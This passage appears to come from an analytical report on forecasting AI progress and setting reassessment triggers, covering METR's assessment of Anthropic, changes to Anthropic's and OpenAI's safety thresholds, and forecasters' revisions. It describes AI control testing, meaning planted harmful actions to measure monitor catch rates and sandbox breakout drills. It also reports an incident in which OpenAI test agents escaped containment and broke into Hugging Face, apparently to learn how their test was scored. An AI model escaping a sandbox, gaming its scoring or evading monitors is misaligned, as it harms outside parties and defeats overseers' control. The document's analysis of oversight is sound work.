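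Access is also slow. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model in that time. The assessment covers only Anthropic, so a forecaster can't use it to learn whether OpenAI or Google has passed a factor of two.

Compulsory reporting would cover every company subject to the law, including those that would never invite an evaluator in. thezvi supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Regular required reports would be more useful for a trigger than a single subpoena, because the forecaster could rely on having a reading by a known date.

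McCandlish's reasons for the redactions are mainly about publication. They apply less to a confidential report to a government agency, provided that the agency can keep the report secret and has staff who understand it. The agency could then publish its own conclusion, much as METR did. The public would still have to trust the agency, but the company wouldn't choose what the agency saw.

A reporting law also has to specify what companies measure. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to publish figures like its own but, according to Business Today, acknowledges that there is no standard method. If companies can choose their own methods, they will be tempted to pick ones that keep them below the threshold. The law could require them to report the central estimate, its range, the results under several named methods, and the date each model became available to most employees. Those dates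 would reveal unreleased models, such as one that Anthropic finished training in July and used internally for up to four months before METR's assessment described it.

### Expiry dates and lost visibility

A forecaster who cannot reliably measure the deciding variable can give her assumption an expiry date. After that date, she stops relying on the assumption unless there is new evidence that it holds.

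For a quantity that used to be measurable and doubles every T months, she can calculate the date from the last reliable reading:

months until expiry = T × log₂(threshold ÷ last reliable reading).

METR put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026. The office's threshold of 40 hours is 1.7 doublings above that. With a doubling time of four months, the assumption that no model had crossed the threshold would have expired about seven months later, in September. With a doubling time of three months, it would have expired in July. The office could have set those dates in February, before it knew that METR's tests would reach their limit. If starting late would be much worse than starting early, the office should use the fastest doubling time it considers plausible.

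If a variable has no earlier reading to extrapolate from, the forecaster can estimate the chance that the assumption fails in any given month. Suppose she starts with a 10 percent chance that it is already false and thinks a true assumption has a 3 percent chance of failing each month. Without new evidence, the chance that it is false passes 20 percent in the fourth month. The assumption should expire then if a missed change is four times as harmful as a false alarm, because 20 percent is the threshold for a review in that case. With a 1 percent monthly chance of failure, it would expire after about a year.

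Even a good estimate goes out of date. METR's data on Anthropic end on 29 October 2026, and the company had finished training three models in the four months before that. A forecaster might reasonably stop relying on METR's estimate at the end of January 2027 unless someone repeats the work.

An expiry date on an assumption can become a formality, as it did when the British Cabinet reviewed the Ten-Year Rule every year and kept renewing it. An expiry date is more useful if renewal requires evidence from after the last review, and if the forecaster has decided in advance what to assume if there is none. Expiry dates can also force unnecessary reviews, because they pass whether or not anything has changed. An office that let every assumption lapse after three months would spend most of its time on reviews.

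The forecaster can also treat the loss of a measurement as a trigger, but how much she should infer from it depends on the cause. If evaluators can no longer measure a model's abilities because it completes all their tasks, that is evidence that it is more capable, whereas running out of funding is not. METR's failed developer trial falls between these cases. Developers might refuse to work without AI because it saves them a lot of time or because they have got used to it, and those in the 2025 trial were wrong about how much it helped. Whatever the cause, the forecaster should bring the expiry date forward, since she can no longer expect a warning.

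Forecasters can sometimes infer how much a company's research has accelerated from its silence. Suppose research has accelerated by factors of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 at three companies, and outsiders assume that any silent company is at the average of the silent ones. If all three are silent, that average is 1.8, so the company at 1.2 gains by publishing its lower figure. The average of the other two is then 2.1, which gives the company at 1.8 a reason to publish as well. Outsiders can now infer that the remaining company is the fastest. But this works only if publishing has few drawbacks for the companies and readers can verify the figures. A company at 1.2 may stay silent because it fears that publishing would help its rivals, and a forecaster who takes its silence as a sign of rapid acceleration will be wrong.

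### Reversing the default

In the examples so far, the forecaster has kept her assumption until enough evidence counted against it. She could instead refuse to rely on it until enough evidence supported it. With plenty of evidence, the choice hardly matters, because both rules should eventually lead to the same answer. But when the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence can't change her view, so whether she relies on the assumption depends entirely on which rule she chose.

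The earlier rule for comparing harms can help her choose. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned and tests can't change that figure. If relying on a misaligned model would be four times as harmful as needlessly restricting an aligned one, the threshold for restricting it is 20 percent, so she can keep using it. If it would be 20 times as harmful, the threshold is just under 5 percent, so she should restrict it. If she reverses the default, she is in effect judging that a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

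Requiring proof of alignment is easy to defend for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but the developer may have no way to provide it. If a clean test is no evidence of alignment, testing can't distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one, and the requirement would keep both out of use indefinitely. American analysts made a similar demand of Iraq in 2002, and Iraq couldn't meet it.

A safety argument can also be inadequate when the risk is low. METR found that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't support its conclusion, but later agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Under a strictly reversed default, the February report would have failed regardless of the actual risk. Supporters of the reversal would reply that a company should have to fix its argument before it continues. That requirement would have a downside, though a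 much smaller one than a permanent ban.

Competition makes the rule hard for one company to keep. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. A company that stops alone falls behind competitors that continue, and may reduce the total risk very little. A law could apply the same default to every company, but only within the countries that adopted it.

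A developer can reverse the default and assume that the model may be misaligned, without banning it. It limits what the model can do, so that the plan depends on those limits rather than on the model's aims. These limits, unlike the aims, can fail in ways people can observe. Besides running the shutdown drills described earlier, staff can try to break out of the model's sandbox, or plant 200 harmful actions in its work and count how many the monitors catch.

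If the monitors catch 180 of the 200 planted actions, the developer can estimate that they catch 90 percent of actions like those. This estimate is only a proxy, because staff planted the actions and a capable model evading detection might choose others. But the developer can set a threshold for the estimate and repeat the exercise with each new model, which it can't do with the model's aims.

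## What happens after a trigger fires

A developer that tests its monitors by planting 200 harmful actions in each new model's work will eventually get a bad result, such as the monitors catching only 120 when it wanted them to catch at least 180. Someone then has to decide whether to keep using the model, perhaps a week before its planned release. TEPCO's managers had an equally clear number in 2008, but they had no duty to act on it.

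### Automatic action, review or advice

The developer can choose in advance how to respond to a low score. An automatic rule commits it to a fixed action, as with a tripwire. A compulsory review requires a named person to reconsider the assumption by a deadline and record a decision. If the trigger is advisory, analysts report the score and leaders decide what, if anything, to do.

| Design | Response to a score of 120 | Advantage | Weakness |
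|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | Staff stop using the model until the monitors catch 180 | Nobody can put off the response | A false alarm is expensive, so people have more reason to dispute the score |
| Compulsory review | The head of security decides within 14 days and publishes her reasons | She can allow for things nobody foresaw | She can decide to do nothing |
| Advice only | Analysts send leaders a memo | It costs little, so the threshold can be low | Leaders can ignore the memo |

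RAND names no reviewer and sets no deadline for its two example triggers, so in practice they are close to advice. Sarma and colleagues warn that earlier AI milestones led to little policy change, and that people dispute thresholds once AI systems reach them.

Their study suggests that leaders have made too little use of forecasts partly because a forecast rarely shows how their decisions would affect the outcome. A minister who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new law would lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want to match each response to the evidence that matters for it. For example, security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, while help for workers can depend on observed job losses. This leaves less to argue about, because an official deciding whether to protect a power grid doesn't have to settle whether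 a model counts as AGI.

The warning applies to compulsory reviews too. A government that ignored earlier milestones could hold a review on time, publish its reasons and change nothing.

### The case for binding commitments

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues for deciding on the response in advance. He proposes if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't. A developer that has prepared doesn't have to stop when it reaches the tripwire, or pay for expensive protections years before it needs them.

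Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for severe dangers that are hard to protect against. If a protection is quick and cheap, a company can adopt it as soon as the danger seems plausible. He looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and that pose a substantial chance of causing over $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing over $100 billion. His six candidates concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

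Karnofsky criticised companies' existing thresholds as vague. OpenAI's framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. He proposes a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but evaluators would have no harder test to give it. He argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

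Developers can use easier tests until models start to pass them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass an easy test 95 percent of the time, and a model without it 30 percent of the time. If the model fails, the developer's estimate drops to under 1 percent. But if models without the capability later start passing 90 percent of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at about 10 percent, and the developer needs a harder test.

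A limit evaluation for AI research is harder to design. Evaluators can test one model on a task in a few weeks, but they would have to observe a whole company for months to detect a doubling in the pace of research.

Critics of such commitments can object that nobody knows enough yet to choose good thresholds, and that a bad one could obstruct useful work. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that early commitments will be vague and poorly justified. But he thinks thorough research could take decades, so companies should release, test and improve their commitments as they would early versions of software. He suggests that critics focus on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

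A company that can revise its threshold as routinely as it updates software can also raise it just before complying becomes burdensome. A revision may correct a mistake or weaken a promise, and outsiders often can't tell which. A company could reassure them by applying each revision only to models it starts training afterwards, so that a model about to cross the old threshold would still be subject to it.

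Anthropic's case shows how much people can disagree about what a company has promised. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the third version of its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and had invited people to hold the company to it.

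### How Anthropic's AI research threshold changed

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold several times, as the version history kept by Anthropic shows.

| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerating progress |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds with separate safeguards |
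| 3.0 | February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Doubling the pace of progress in capabilities, as distinct from researchers' productivity |

In 2025 Anthropic used effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, to measure dramatic acceleration. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be a factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

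Whether the pace has doubled can depend on the choice of baseline. On Epoch AI's index, 16 points a year would be about double the pace in the years before April 2024, but almost the same as the pace since then. Anthropic's second comparison guards against this by using the company's own fastest progress before AI gave much help as the baseline.

According to Zinner, the current policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, provided it also seems likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

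### What the threshold obliges Anthropic to do

Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and reassessing the model. For the entry-level research threshold, it also had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as setting the safeguards required at each capability level, backed by a commitment to pause development.

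That was close to an automatic rule. Under the third version, Anthropic lists its plans for reaching the threshold and describes its progress to outside reviewers in risk reports. It intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. Zinner reports that the policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

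The new arrangement is closer to a compulsory review. One advantage over the old one is that Anthropic has less reason to deny reaching a threshold if that won't stop its work. For the same reason, outsiders can be less sure that reaching a threshold will change anything.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed it

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the entry-level research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy. Entry-level automation is not one of the two routes in the current policy.

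A sceptic could say that Anthropic removed a threshold it was about to cross, though the company did do part of the work that crossing would have required. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's published estimates of acceleration rose over the autumn. thezvi cites at least 1.5 from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR published its own figure of 1.9 in early November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but credited the investigation to her colleagues, then wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

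Cotra's view went further than the formal review, in which METR called a crossing by 15 July only plausible. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't happened by then. The two positions are compatible because Cotra had also read the assessment of Anthropic's pace in October, where METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

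Anthropic first responded the same day METR released its findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who had defended the redactions, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised a report in the coming weeks on Anthropic's compliance with its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

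Anthropic next addressed the question in a prospectus filed with the American financial regulator, as it was about to sell shares to the public. In the October version, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report from Gizmodo, describes the same change between the two November filings.

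In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. Anthropic could be right about that model and still expect later models to double the pace of research. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. A company can face lawsuits if it hides a known risk from investors, so the share sale may have given Anthropic a stronger reason to disclose the change than its voluntary policy did.

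Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. Benchmark scores show how quickly research was moving when the company made its models, so waiting for a clear doubling in the scores would leave less time to respond. But for outside forecasters, an expectation is even harder to check than a measurement. The filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment also included its forecasts for future models.

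Anthropic could have made its expectation testable without revealing its methods. For example, it could have published its probability that the measured pace would exceed twice the baseline by June 2027. Others could then check that forecast against the next outside assessment.

It is also unclear how much changed on 10 November. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic had meant to have its new security and monitoring in place by then, but in the filing the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. If it had to plan its response after the trigger fired, it lost some of the benefit of choosing a threshold early.

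### OpenAI's classification in November 2026

On 17 November, a week after Anthropic's filing, OpenAI reported reaching a threshold of its own, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, it rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating in that category. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far and tightened its internal security.

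In one test, the models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87 percent, and Sol cut it by 14.59 percent. Those cuts make training 1.75 and 1.17 times as fast, respectively. These were short experiments on a small model, so they don't show that Astra would speed up OpenAI's research as a whole by a similar factor.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a model reached the High level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Two honest judges could easily disagree about whether a model met this standard, since the model might write code faster than any engineer but need constant checking.

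In their November announcements, OpenAI rated a model it had already built, while Anthropic judged its overall pace and what it expected from unreleased models, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as measurements of the same quantity. Either announcement would be a good reason to reopen the assumption that AI speeds up research by less than a factor of two, but OpenAI's rating doesn't imply that the factor has reached two.

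### The European duty to update a model report

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these thresholds themselves. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes a different approach to the most powerful models. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

Before putting such a model on the European market, a company that has signed the code must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's most serious risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The code's examples include a substantial change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model, and new evidence that its evaluations were unreliable.

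A requirement to revisit a safety case when one of its assumptions fails works like a reassessment trigger for the whole argument. The company doesn't have to predict which assumption will fail, which helps with dangers nobody listed. For example, if a model was safe only because monitors caught its bad behaviour, and outside testers then found a way past them, the company would have to revisit its case even if it had set no threshold for that weakness.

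The company also owes this duty to an outside body, the AI Office, which receives the updated report. But the company is usually the first to judge whether its grounds are "reasonable" and whether the damage to its argument is "material", and those terms leave almost as much room for disagreement as "dramatic acceleration". The code also applies to particular models, so a general doubling in a company's pace of research might not require an update until it affected the case for one of them.

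### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest trigger of 2026 was one nobody had planned. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to isolate them. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

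Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company would also change its framework.

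The incident made it hard to keep assuming that a test environment would contain the agents inside it. Nobody had to interpret a benchmark to see that agents had broken into another company, whereas Anthropic and METR could spend months debating whether research had doubled in speed. OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack private, because Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI knew who was responsible.

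This way of managing risk has drawbacks, though, because OpenAI responded after the harm had occurred and decided for itself how long to pause and what would justify restarting. In late September it imposed a broader pause after further incidents, which suggests that its first changes hadn't fully solved the problem. OpenAI may also have started looking harder and caught more incidents.

OpenAI or another developer could turn the experience into a planned trigger by committing to stop a class of tests whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and to restart them only after an independent evaluator has tried and failed to reproduce the escape. If the sandbox blocks an attempt, the developer could require a review instead. Blocked attempts should be more common than successful ones, so reviewing them would give the developer a better chance of finding a weakness before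 anyone outside is harmed.

### Why people argue fired triggers away

Vague wording lets people agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. A comment quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, describes an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median twofold uplift. If the threshold meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, the survey would have suggested that Anthropic had reached it, provided the researchers judged their own uplift correctly, but the survey couldn't settle the matter if the threshold meant a doubling of progress in capabilities. Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading in April 2026, seven months before it declared the threshold met, which was much better than doing so during the dispute.

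Judges with a stake in the outcome can distort the decision to review even if everyone is honest about the evidence. In the earlier case, a miss is four times as harmful as an unnecessary review, so a review is worthwhile above a 20 percent chance of failure. If the company would suffer only a quarter of the harm from a miss, a miss would be no worse for it than an unnecessary review, and its own interests would justify a review only above 50 percent (1 ÷ (1 + 1)).

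A mistaken halt rated 6 on that scale, which put the threshold for halting at 60 percent. The company's threshold is 6 ÷ (6 + 1), or about 86 percent. If the chance of failure is 70 percent given the evidence, an outsider would call for a halt, but the company would have reason to keep going. Triggers with stricter consequences therefore need a more independent judge.

Outside reviewers don't fully solve this problem while companies control what the reviewers can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who made only minor changes after the company's feedback. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators.

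**Moving the threshold** can let a company comply with its current rules while breaking an earlier promise. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, including the warning signs it would test for, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force lacked the detailed tests for those warning signs.

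Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The company had published a marked-up copy of the policy showing the change, but its main version history didn't highlight the dropped promise, so an outsider who relied on that page could have missed it.

More precise rules would prevent some of these arguments, but they can also give the wrong result. Suppose Anthropic had agreed in January 2026 to respond if METR's central estimate of the company's pace reached twice the baseline. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the baseline wouldn't have fired the trigger in November, although Anthropic decided that month that it had met the threshold. A rule requiring a response at a 20 percent chance of a doubling would have fired, because METR's confidence interval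 implies, by a rough calculation, about a 40 percent chance that the true figure was above two.

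## How AI forecasters revised when their assumptions failed

Forecasters outside AI companies have no product to delay when an assumption fails, so they can revise more freely than developers can. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026 and published its reasons each time.

### Three revisions by the AI Futures Project

The group began the year expecting slower progress than it once had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the group's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, partly because the newer model assumed smaller speed-ups from early AI.

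The AI Futures Project based its April revision mainly on METR's time horizons, an indicator it already used. A new version of METR's tests showed a faster trend, which Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued. The forecasters therefore shortened their estimated doubling times, which brought forward their forecast date for the automated coder. They also cited the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

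Some researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave this a little weight because, it reasoned, if nobody at those companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

In August, the forecasters' methods changed more than their dates. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. The new revenue method used the leading company's revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lifland and colleagues extended that curve and guessed how much a company would earn when it had just built an automated coder.

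They also compared events with the dated predictions in *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The mean across individual predictions, rather than categories, was 75 percent, and the median was 84 percent. By August the group's range was 70 to 90 percent. Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 75 percent implied an automated coder in mid-2027 and a pace of 60 percent implied one in early 2028. He moved his own forecast one month earlier as a result.

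The August update's "minor code changes" included a correction that now looks important. To save work, the forecasters had treated the current pace of progress in their model as the pace people would have achieved without AI. They dropped this shortcut because they thought AI was starting to speed up research noticeably, though their estimates of the speed-up stayed modest.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic five days after it was published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they inferred that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches METR's estimates of a 1.9 overall multiple with 80 percent of the increase due to AI, since 80 percent of 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a factor that high by November.

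A trigger set at a factor of two wouldn't have fired at 1.7. The forecasters revised because the figure was so far from what their model had led them to expect. Speeding up a whole project by a factor of 1.7 also takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the earlier example, where a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, staff would have to do their half 5.7 times as fast.

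All the authors now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. They defined this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

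They used several methods to get there:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
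| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match a factor of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

Most of these rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in those data could move several dates together. Davidson's model also assumes that better software can keep accelerating progress without more computing power. The group added research taste to its methods.

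### Keeping the runs that match the evidence

The last method in the table is a quick way to repair a model that has made a bad prediction. The forecasters give each parameter in the AI Futures Model a range of values. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the model to produce one possible future, and repeats this many times. The forecast is normally the spread of dates across all the runs.

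In November the group kept the same ranges but used only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and took the median date from those runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 100 runs:

| Runs | Speed-up in November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 | 2032 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2029 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2027 |

The median date is 2032. If a forecaster keeps only the runs at 1.7, the median moves to 2027 and is based on only four runs.

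This treats 1.7 as certain, despite the wide range around METR's estimate. A gentler method allows for measurement error by keeping every run and weighting it by how likely METR's finding would be if that run's speed-up were the true one. Suppose the chance of METR's finding is 5 percent for a true speed-up of 1.2, 20 percent for 1.4 and 50 percent for 1.7. The three groups then have weights of 4, 3.2 and 2, or 43, 35 and 22 percent of the total, and the median is now 2029.

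In August, Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He lowered these to 60 and 80 percent, then reweighted the model's runs to match so that his forecasts for later milestones would change too. By a rough calculation, runs with an automated coder before 2030 kept six-sevenths of their weight, those with one between 2030 and 2035 kept all of it, and later ones counted about double.

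A second observation can change the forecast again. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most runs that reached 1.7 in November had grown even faster. A forecaster who matches only the latest reading may therefore keep runs that fit the current level but not the growth rate.

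Researchers can also test what the surviving runs imply. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched that of a median human researcher. If tests showed it was much worse, the runs would have reached 1.7 for the wrong reason, and the forecaster should trust the runs' dates less.

### When no run is right

Filtering can only select from futures the model can produce. Suppose Anthropic's acceleration came partly from a one-off improvement that the model leaves out, such as a new way of training on easily checked tasks. Every surviving run would then reach 1.7 through self-reinforcing automation and keep accelerating. The filter would give a confident date even if progress was about to return to its old pace.

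A surprising observation is evidence that the model may be missing something. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her model is badly wrong, and that a speed-up of 1.7 has a 4 percent chance if the model is right and a 40 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing that speed-up multiplies the odds that the model is wrong by 10, from 1:19 to 10:19, which raises the probability to about 34 percent. If she only filters the runs, she ignores this evidence and relies on the model as much as before.

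In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, estimated when advanced AI would arrive by comparing the computing power of AI systems with that of the brain. Her median was in the early 2050s. She and Tom Davidson, who built on her work, were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the true figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the lower rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient and the higher rate makes them 243 times as efficient. A forecaster who had allowed only rates from 20 to 50 percent could not have found the right one by filtering.

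Cotra had said in her report that she had done very little research into trends in algorithms, so a reader deciding which assumption to watch could have started with the one about those trends.

Besides filtering, Lifland and colleagues asked why their model had been wrong and considered both badly chosen parameters and faults in the model's structure. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the automated-coder level. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, so they revised their dates before they knew what had gone wrong.

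In 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal had raised a similar objection, arguing that the forecasters' earlier model had neither a strong conceptual basis nor support from existing data. He advised people to prefer plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and had used other evidence too. That is a fair defence, and the simple extrapolations in November served the same purpose, but it is less reassuring to a planner who has seen only the headline date.

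### A panel's forecasts and what happened

The AI Futures Project used unusual methods, but many other forecasters had also expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results in October.

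| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32 percent | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
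| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4 percent | 5.7 percent |

Todd forecast higher scores than most people did on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but his forecasts were still much too low. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

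In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved one, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by December 2027. He had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than producing new insights.

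Todd also explains two earlier mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts between the old trend and the new one. He had also underrated small gains on benchmarks. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because scores tend to grow by a roughly constant factor at first. A forecaster who waits for a score to reach 10 percent may miss three doublings from 1.25 percent. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

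Scoring forecasts before their target dates is biased toward finding them too cautious. In October, the results could already show that a forecast of three hours by December was too low, but not yet that a forecast of 40 hours was too high. If half of all forecasters were too cautious and half too bold, an early count would find mostly cautious ones. The FrontierMath and programming results hold up despite this bias, since both scores beat Todd's forecasts a year early. But Todd acknowledges that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still turn out too high.

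The misses in the table also overlap. Anyone who assumed that progress would slow back to its old trend would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so those three misses count for less than three independent ones would. Most forecasters were right about the wider economy, where they expected no large effect on national output or employment by now.

### Naam's evidence from real work

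Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters now revising towards earlier dates are relying on a different bad assumption, that AI's success on benchmarks tracks its success at real work. He made a sceptical case in September, before METR's report, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). In November he added figures from inside two companies.

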